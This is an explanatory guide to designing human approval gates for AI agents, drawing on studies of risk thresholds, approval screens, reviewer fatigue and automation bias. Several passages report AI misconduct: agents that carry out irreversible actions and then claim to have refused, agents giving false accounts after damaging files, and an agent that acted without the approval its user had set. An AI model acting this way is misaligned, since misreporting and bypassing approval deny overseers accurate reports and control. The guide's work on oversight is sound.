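| Reviewed cases assumed to end correctly | GPT-5.4: share needing review | Sonnet 5: share needing review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
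| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two agents need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but the gap is 27 points when reviewers are weak. The assumed reviewer accuracy also limits what any policy can achieve. If reviewers get 90% of cases right and the agents do worse than that on the cases they don't send for review, no amount of review can bring overall accuracy above 90%.

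In READY, weaker reviewers have to see more cases, whereas the retailer's threshold formula sends them fewer, because the goals differ. The retailer wants to save money, and a weaker reviewer saves less per case. A hospital with a fixed accuracy target has to meet it whatever the cost, so it needs more reviews when each one adds less accuracy.

The 90% figure includes cases that the agent had already got right, so it isn't a catch rate. It is also the same for every case, though cases the agent is unsure about may be hard for clinicians too. A hospital would need to measure its own clinicians on those cases before relying on the table.

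### Cases where a person can't help

Choosing cases by risk score can send the wrong ones to reviewers even when the score is accurate. Suppose a customer says that a parcel never arrived, and the courier has no record either way. The agent may well be wrong about this refund, but if the reviewer can't find out more than the agent did, the review wastes $2. A risk score doesn't account for this because it measures only *p*, and the formula's catch rate also varies from case to case.

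In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's work in ALFWorld up to a chosen point, then tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, or giving up. Among the points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, and the score didn't separate the two groups.

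Correcting a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions, because the correction left the cases ranked in the same order.

The researchers then trained a controller on the results of all three options to learn when a handover helps. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a system that relied on the risk of failure handed over 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. The new controller handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

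The helper in this test was another AI model, and the agents were small, so the results may not apply to human reviewers. Some of the improvement may also have come from better decisions about when to give up. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the help was a second check by the same model.

A retailer could collect similar data without replaying anything, by logging which reviews improved the outcome. It could then learn which kinds of refund its reviewers can correct.

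### Letting the agent ask for help

The agent may have information that a rule or a separate score doesn't reflect, such as a contradiction between two documents it has just read. Letting the agent ask for help makes use of this information, but only if it asks at the right times.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, abusive comments and films. Each model predicted a decision, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and received a hint about how reliable such predictions were. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

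Each model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it would send half of its cases for review. Estimates ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so those two tended to send cases for review even when the hint suggested they were almost certainly right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious, and GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, far above GPT-5-mini's. If a retailer switched to a new model, its reviewers could suddenly have several times as many cases, or hardly any.

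Without the hint, a model's choices imply an estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). An accurate average can hide large errors on particular cases. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

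DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking a person, so the best policy was to ask whenever the chance of being right was below 75%.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B: correct choices to act or ask | GPT-5-mini: correct choices to act or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
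| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. After learning from examples that calculated the expected cost step by step, Qwen made the right choice almost every time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training. But it took its accuracy from the hint and had not learned how reliable it was. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up a figure, usually too high, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

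Agents also overlook gaps in what they know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made unclear three to five important details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated person about these gaps using a tool. On the database tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex raised 14%. On the programming tasks, no model raised more than 37%.

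Many of the questions the agents did ask were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the details, but 39% when it had to ask for them. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it improved on both kinds of task.

In *DelegationBench*, every model chose to ask less often when it carried out a task itself than when it judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A retailer that showed its agent sample refunds and asked whether a person should check them could therefore be badly misled about how often the agent would ask in practice. It would learn more by running the agent with a dummy refund tool and counting how often the agent stops to ask.

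Clear instructions help agents make the right decision. Three of the models did so at least 97% of the time when Pochampally gave them explicit rules. But the company shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of whether it stopped, because *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused it.

### Combining the triggers

Using more than one trigger makes sense because they miss different things. In the clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues tested a fixed rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and left the rest to the confidence cutoff. The average share of cases needing review was 48.9%, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone, although they had expected the added rule to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time and definite ones 76%, so the type of verdict helped predict errors.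 If the agents got better at the indeterminate cases, the rule would become wasteful, and it includes no way to detect that improvement.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses all three triggers. The software first checks each action against hard rules, such as a ban on editing certain files. It then uses a score learned from the developer's past approvals and refusals to decide whether the action goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a note for later, or waits for approval. The agent can also stop and ask if it is unsure.

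In a small test, an AI judge decided that four of eleven changes needed approval under a cautious developer's preferences. Hedwig stopped for approval on all four and on two others. Claude Code, which had the preferences as written instructions, stopped for only two of the four. With a more relaxed developer, Hedwig stopped unnecessarily four times, and Claude Code never did. This was one run on two simple tasks with invented developers, and only Hedwig started with a history of their decisions. Still, the two missed changes show why a company should put its most important rules in the software around the agent as well as in the agent's instructions.

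If the score is trained on past approvals, and a reviewer approved refunds without reading them, it will rate similar refunds as safe and fewer of them will go to review. The retailer would do better to train the score on which refunds later turned out to be wrong.

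## Showing reviewers what they need to judge an action

Once a company has chosen which proposals to review, it has to decide what to show reviewers. An approval screen often shows the next tool call and little else. A wrong action can look harmless there when the mistake happened several steps earlier.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has allowed the agent to send files and the auditor is the right recipient. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know that the user limited the auditor to summary totals and that the file contains raw invoice rows.

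The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden account, is visible in the request itself. Displaying the recipient more clearly helps reviewers catch that kind of violation, but it wouldn't help with the invoices.

Sometimes reviewers can't tell what even the next step will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Among the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. People mostly report failures, so these figures don't describe agents in general, but they are a good reason not to let the agent write the approval screen.

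### Four approval screens compared

The invoice example comes from a November 2026 study of four approval screens. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each screen to 20 of them. Each person judged 12 proposed actions, which made 960 decisions. Half the actions broke the user's instructions.

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact tool arguments.
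- The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The linked screen contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the decision. It put the user's instructions first, stated the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, and linked that statement to the events behind it. In the invoice case, it said that the attachment came from raw rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the instructions.

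| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the plain prompt to 75.8% with the linked screen. The wrong-rejection rate also rose, from 8.3% to 14.2%, and decisions took twice as long.

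Most of the improvement came from the extra information in the log, which accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 points by which unsafe approvals fell. Linking the evidence came with a further drop of 8.3 points, which could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and cases, the estimated drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. A company that can't build a linked screen could therefore expect much of the benefit from a plain log, though with slightly slower decisions.

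The linked screen was no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such actions with each screen. The researchers suspect that a single statement is too short to explain these cases, and they suggest showing how each file led to the next.

Real reviewers rarely face a queue in which half the requests are bad. If violations are rare, reviewers may stop looking for them, and the catch rates in the table would be higher than in practice. The volunteers also judged invented cases, with none of their own money or customers at stake.

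Still, wrong rejections matter when a company chooses a screen. If the retailer's reviewers behaved like the volunteers and checked all 1,000 refunds, the linked screen would stop about nine more wrong refunds a day than the plain prompt, worth $1,850, but would also reject about 57 more good ones. Before counting the extra reading time, the linked screen would be the better choice only if each wrong rejection cost less than about $33. On the 200 refunds that the risk score flags, where errors are more common, the limit would be about $124.

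### Microsoft's studies of agent traces

Some agents produce a trace, a step-by-step account of their work with screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people use these traces to check Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. On the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price in six of the 12 attempts and estimated it instead. Only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant believed a log that recorded the agent putting three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

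The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Participants used each display on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The checklist also took the longest to use.

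Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent had carried out each one correctly.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

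| | Ordinary trace | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new screen helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident than before. With only 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain, including the time saved. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

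The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the screen showed a green tick, which the researchers think may have added to the false confidence.

In the four-screen study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the linked screen than with any other. That screen took its facts from a software log of the agent's actions and gave no verdict. Either feature might explain the better result, but so might the different tasks used in the two studies.

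### Building the screen

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for preparing an approval screen.

1. Restate the user's limits in their original words. Otherwise the reviewer has to judge the action from memory. The limits also matter to the software that checks actions automatically. In a separate test of the software behind the linked screen, it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it compared the action with the user's limits and 30 without them, and its false alarms rose from five to 15 in 120 legitimate cases.
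2. Show the exact action. The tool, amount and recipient should come from the call that will run. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping facts that the software has verified apart from the model's own summary. If the screen includes the agent's reasons, it should label them as the agent's.
3. State the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps. The statement should describe what will happen and leave the decision to the reviewer.
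4. Link each claim to the recorded events behind it. This requires software that tracks where information came from. In the four-screen study's design, a new file inherits the sources of every file the agent read to make it. This can link a file to data that the agent read but never copied, so the reviewer needs to be able to open the events and check.
5. Mark missing evidence. A blank space can look like the absence of a problem. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* also distinguishes evidence that is missing from evidence that is out of date or hidden for privacy. A reviewer can fetch a missing record but may need someone else's permission to see a hidden one.

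Omitting information makes a review screen easier to read, but it can remove a fact that would have changed the reviewer's decision. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers should still be able to access whatever the screen omits and inspect the rule used to select what it shows.

### Making an approval cover one action

An approval should apply only to the arguments the reviewer saw, because a careful decision is worth little if the software then runs something else. European payment rules work this way for remote payments. The payer's approval code covers a particular amount and payee, and changing either one invalidates the code.

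Agent software often allows an action to change after a reviewer has approved it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten systems for running agents and found this problem in four of the eight they could check.

The facts behind a request can also change while its arguments stay the same. For example, a colleague might refund an order while the agent's request for the same refund is still waiting for approval. Just before the tool runs, the software should check that the facts shown to the reviewer still hold, and ask for approval again if they don't.

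The software also has to make sure that someone made a decision. Jarmak built a queue for actions that required human approval and later found that actions could bypass it. Some scripts let the action go ahead when a component was missing, so the system could report an approval that no one had given.

Users may not know when software has made the decision for them. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The researchers concluded that an automatic reviewer had approved the action without notifying the user. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to see every request.

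### The objection to summaries

A clear statement of an action's effect saves the reviewer from reading a long log. But the reviewer may then stop checking and miss a mistake in the statement.

An experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supports this worry. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs, and one had an AI-written explanation.

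The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the published acceptance rates, overall accuracy and the 30% error rate.

| Help available | Answers accepted | Average time per correct judgment | Catch rate | Wrong-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 45.8 s | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 33.0 s | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 25.4 s | about 40% | about 2% |

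People with the AI explanation were the fastest and missed the most errors. They were just as confident as the other groups, and overall accuracy didn't clearly differ between the three. The explanation made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, which helped when the answer was right. With the same effect at the retailer, where 97% of refunds are correct, reviewers could approve most of the wrong refunds and still have high overall accuracy.

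The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so its explanations usually argued for acceptance. The three paragraphs saved time without arguing for acceptance, but people who saw only the paragraphs rejected more correct answers, possibly because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. When answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the AI explanation.

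*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another large experiment with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Some of Microsoft's participants also accepted wrong answers because the screen showed evidence for them.

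Jarmak distinguishes an explanation, which describes why an output might be right, from a practical way to discover that it is wrong. For example, "The customer is owed a refund because the parcel was lost" is an explanation, while a link to the courier's delivery record lets the reviewer check whether the parcel was lost.

The objection is therefore strong against summaries that argue for approval. Its strength against neutral statements of effect is harder to judge, because the four-screen study showed people only correct statements. In practice, some would be wrong or absent. In the researchers' test on 120 violations, the software detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. When it could observe only part of the agent's activity, it detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. The researchers say the next step is to show people deliberately wrong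 summaries and measure how many they catch. Until someone runs that test, a company should treat the statement as a guide to the evidence and expect reviewers to open the links.

### One refund request

Suppose a customer paid $200 for a $120 jacket and $80 shoes. The shoes were out of stock, so the retailer refunded $80 on Monday and shipped the jacket. On Friday the customer writes that the parcel never arrived, and the agent proposes a $200 refund.

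A plain prompt would show a $200 refund for a missing parcel on a $200 order, which looks right. The procedure shows the reviewer this instead.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Company limits | Never refund more than the customer paid. Check the courier's record before refunding a missing parcel. |
| Exact action | Refund $200 to the card used for this order. |
| Combined effect | With Monday's $80, refunds on this order would total $280. The customer paid $200. |
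| Recorded events | Links to the payment, Monday's refund and the customer's message |
| Missing evidence | The courier's system did not respond. Nobody has confirmed whether the parcel arrived. |

The limits here are the retailer's. The screen leaves out the full card number and the customer's other orders because the reviewer doesn't need them.

The reviewer can see at once that the amount is too high. Changing it to $120 would fix the arithmetic, but the customer may not be owed a refund, so the reviewer first checks the courier's website, which shows that the parcel went missing at a depot. The reviewer adds this record to the request and changes the refund to $120.

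The approval now covers a single payment of $120 to that card for that order. If a colleague refunds the jacket before the payment goes out, the software cancels the approval and shows the reviewer the new total.

If the software limited the total refunded per order, it would catch the overpayment itself, and the reviewer could spend the three minutes finding out what happened to the parcel. If the courier's website were down too, the reviewer would need a way to put the request on hold, because they would have to guess if the screen offered only "approve" and "refuse".

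## Keeping reviewers attentive

A good approval screen helps only if the reviewer reads it. People who have approved many harmless requests in a row tend to read the next one less carefully. Reviewers also tend to defer to a system that is usually right, overlook rare errors, hurry when work piles up, and treat a passed test as proof that nothing is wrong.

### Anthropic's trial

The clearest evidence of approval fatigue comes from a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the prompt's text had changed.

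Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise as dangerous.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The testers also added little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

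The trial has several limits. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than they would at work, though knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already been through 50 prompts may have included more fast clickers. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The results don't include how often the testers or the automated check refused harmless commands.

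The testers were also busy with coding, and the prompts interrupted them. A retailer's refund reviewers have no other task, so 13.6% is probably too pessimistic for them.

Outside the trial, many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files that Zhong and colleagues examined, the user had let the agent act without asking, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

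Refusing can also be more work than approving. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. They couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, so people who click through prompts may still care what the agent does.

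### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking the other evidence available. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied it well before AI agents existed. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep it on target, watch gauges and press a button when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid sometimes made mistakes and the gauges never did.

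The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Relying on a system that is usually right can therefore be sensible. But it leads to errors in the few cases where the system is wrong, which are the ones a review gate is meant to stop.

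Warning people that the system makes mistakes may not help much. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 more students. Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no clear difference. Nor did telling students they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. But students who learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, though they missed just as many unannounced events.

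A refund reviewer may approve an amount that contradicts the order record, or overlook a problem because the agent's request doesn't mention it. Skitka's results suggest that training can reduce the first error but may do little to reduce the second, which is another reason for the approval screen to mark missing evidence.

### Rare errors and time pressure

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Even trained searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to this problem, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

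People who rarely find a target may miss one because they become quicker to decide that nothing is there, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The researchers attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

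Psychologists found something similar in older experiments on vigilance, where people watch for brief signals over a long period. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals disappear, whereas a medical image stays on screen until the viewer moves on. A refund request also stays on screen, so a reviewer who misses an error usually had enough time to find it.

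Reviewing only the refunds that its risk score flags saves the retailer money. It also means that errors make up a larger share of the cases reviewers see (10.5% instead of 3%), which should help reviewers notice them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for refunds or for agents' actions in general.

Time pressure makes it harder for reviewers to stay attentive. Repeated approval may reflect fatigue or "a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* A refund reviewer who must finish 20 cases an hour has an average of three minutes for each. If one case takes ten minutes, the reviewer can catch up only by looking less closely at the next few. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing productivity targets that reward volume. If the retailer keeps its target, it could at least exclude difficult cases.

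### Relying on passing tests

Software developers often judge an agent's work by signs that are easier to check than the work itself. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from the same company. Participants often took a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject, because they could not check its work.

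*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this kind of checking works. Each of its 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right.

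Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing the code accounts for part of the difference, so the figures don't prove that looking for longer would have revealed the other defects.

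Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

One task was to calculate what a member owed from a list of charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge revealed this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and a refund of the same amount, which should leave a balance of zero.

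In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. In four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A reviewer therefore has to think of a way the action could be wrong, look for evidence of it, and interpret that evidence correctly. An instruction to "review carefully" doesn't help with any of these steps, but a short list of common mistakes might. For refunds, the list could include overlooking an earlier payment on the same order or a delivery record that contradicts the customer.

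After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, and their confidence hardly changed, but they recognised defects more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence.

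These were short tasks with planted defects, and some were much harder than others. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to other work. The more useful finding is that people who missed defects were highly confident, so a company can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

### How more review can reduce safety

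If each additional case makes a reviewer less attentive, a company that sends too many actions for review could increase the number of dangerous ones that get through. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents. Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or an outright block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

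The reviewer's reliability, which is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, *n*, and on the reviewer's capacity, *C*:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

The reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of stopping one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With a capacity *C* of 25, for example, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

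Lowering the risk score cutoff for review sends more dangerous actions to the reviewer, but the reviewer also tires sooner and misses more of them. The safest cutoff balances these two effects.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
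| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two thirds of the actions. But this result follows from a decline in reliability that Turan assumed rather than measured. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, never takes a break, and works through a list in which two thirds of the actions are dangerous. Real reviewers make mistakes from the start, as Anthropic's testers did, and can recover after a rest, so the percentages in the table are not targets for a real gate. The simulation shows that more review can do harm if attention falls fast enough, but not whether it falls that fast in practice.

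Reviewers who see only the riskiest 200 refunds and catch 80% of the errors among them stop 16.8 of the day's 30 errors. If reviewing all 1,000 refunds lowered the catch rate below 56%, the retailer would pay $1,600 more a day and stop fewer errors.

Whether the catch rate would fall that far depends partly on staffing. Reviewing all 1,000 refunds takes 50 hours, or three minutes each. If ten people shared the work, each would review 100 refunds, as many as each of two people would if they split only the riskiest 200. The number of cases would be no more tiring, but fewer of them would contain errors. If two people had to review all 1,000 in an eight-hour day, they would have less than a minute for each.

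### Reducing the number of requests

Asking for approval less often, the obvious remedy for approval fatigue, saves work but doesn't necessarily make people judge the remaining requests more carefully.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

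| How the group gave permission | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model approved routine actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules received 40% fewer approval requests than those who decided on everything, but they stopped fewer unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the approval requests came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show what caused the difference. Counting the time spent setting rules, they didn't clearly save time either.

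The result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer requests over a whole working day. The study took about 11 minutes, which is too short for much fatigue to develop. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully random. Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome, since most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

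Still, a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers will be more careful just because they have fewer cases. It gains more from rules that settle a case completely, such as a limit on the total refunded per order.

### Approving plans instead of actions

Asking people to approve one plan instead of many actions also reduces the number of requests. But people don't always improve the plans they review. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent to complete six everyday tasks, such as making a payment or booking a trip. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan before it started, correct its actions along the way, do both, or do neither.

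Three of the six plans had flaws, and most participants trusted these plans whether or not they could edit them. Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans. That plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then left out one of the transactions. Nobody completed this task without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% of people completed it with editing. The other three plans were perfect, and editing made them worse on average. On one of these tasks, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% among people who couldn't correct the agent's later actions.

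Another of the perfect plans failed because the agent often chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. Among participants who could correct individual actions, 22% to 23% got the right result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who could not. A person who approves only the plan cannot catch this kind of mistake.

The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and current agents would make better plans. People would then have fewer flaws to fix but just as many chances to make a good plan worse. Plan approval is most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as which of two acceptable trips they prefer, but it doesn't replace a review gate before a payment.

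### Breaks and rotation

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and dividing long reviews into shifts. These proposals come from research on fatigue and automation, and the paper does not test them on people who approve agents' actions. The ideas are plausible, since attention recovers with rest, but nobody knows how long a reviewer's shift should be.

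*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together didn't help, nor did forcing people to respond more slowly. The only method that worked was to include short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. These bursts also led to more false alarms, which at a review gate would be wrong rejections.

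A company could create such bursts by planting known errors in the queue (see "Testing the gate and deciding whether to keep it"). But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding cases with known answers did not increase cancer detection compared with having two people read each image.

The retailer could try rotation with little change in total review time. Its flagged refunds already need ten hours of review a day. It could give five customer service workers two hours each instead of giving two people five hours each. It would have to train more people, and each of them would see fewer unusual cases.

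### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer who first sees the agent's proposal, "Refund $200", may judge whether $200 seems reasonable instead of working out what the customer is owed. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's.

At the retailer, the screen would first show the customer's message, the order and the courier's record. The reviewer would have to enter an amount before seeing the agent's proposal, so they couldn't get through the procedure by repeatedly clicking "approve". They would then approve the payment if the two amounts matched and look again if they differed.

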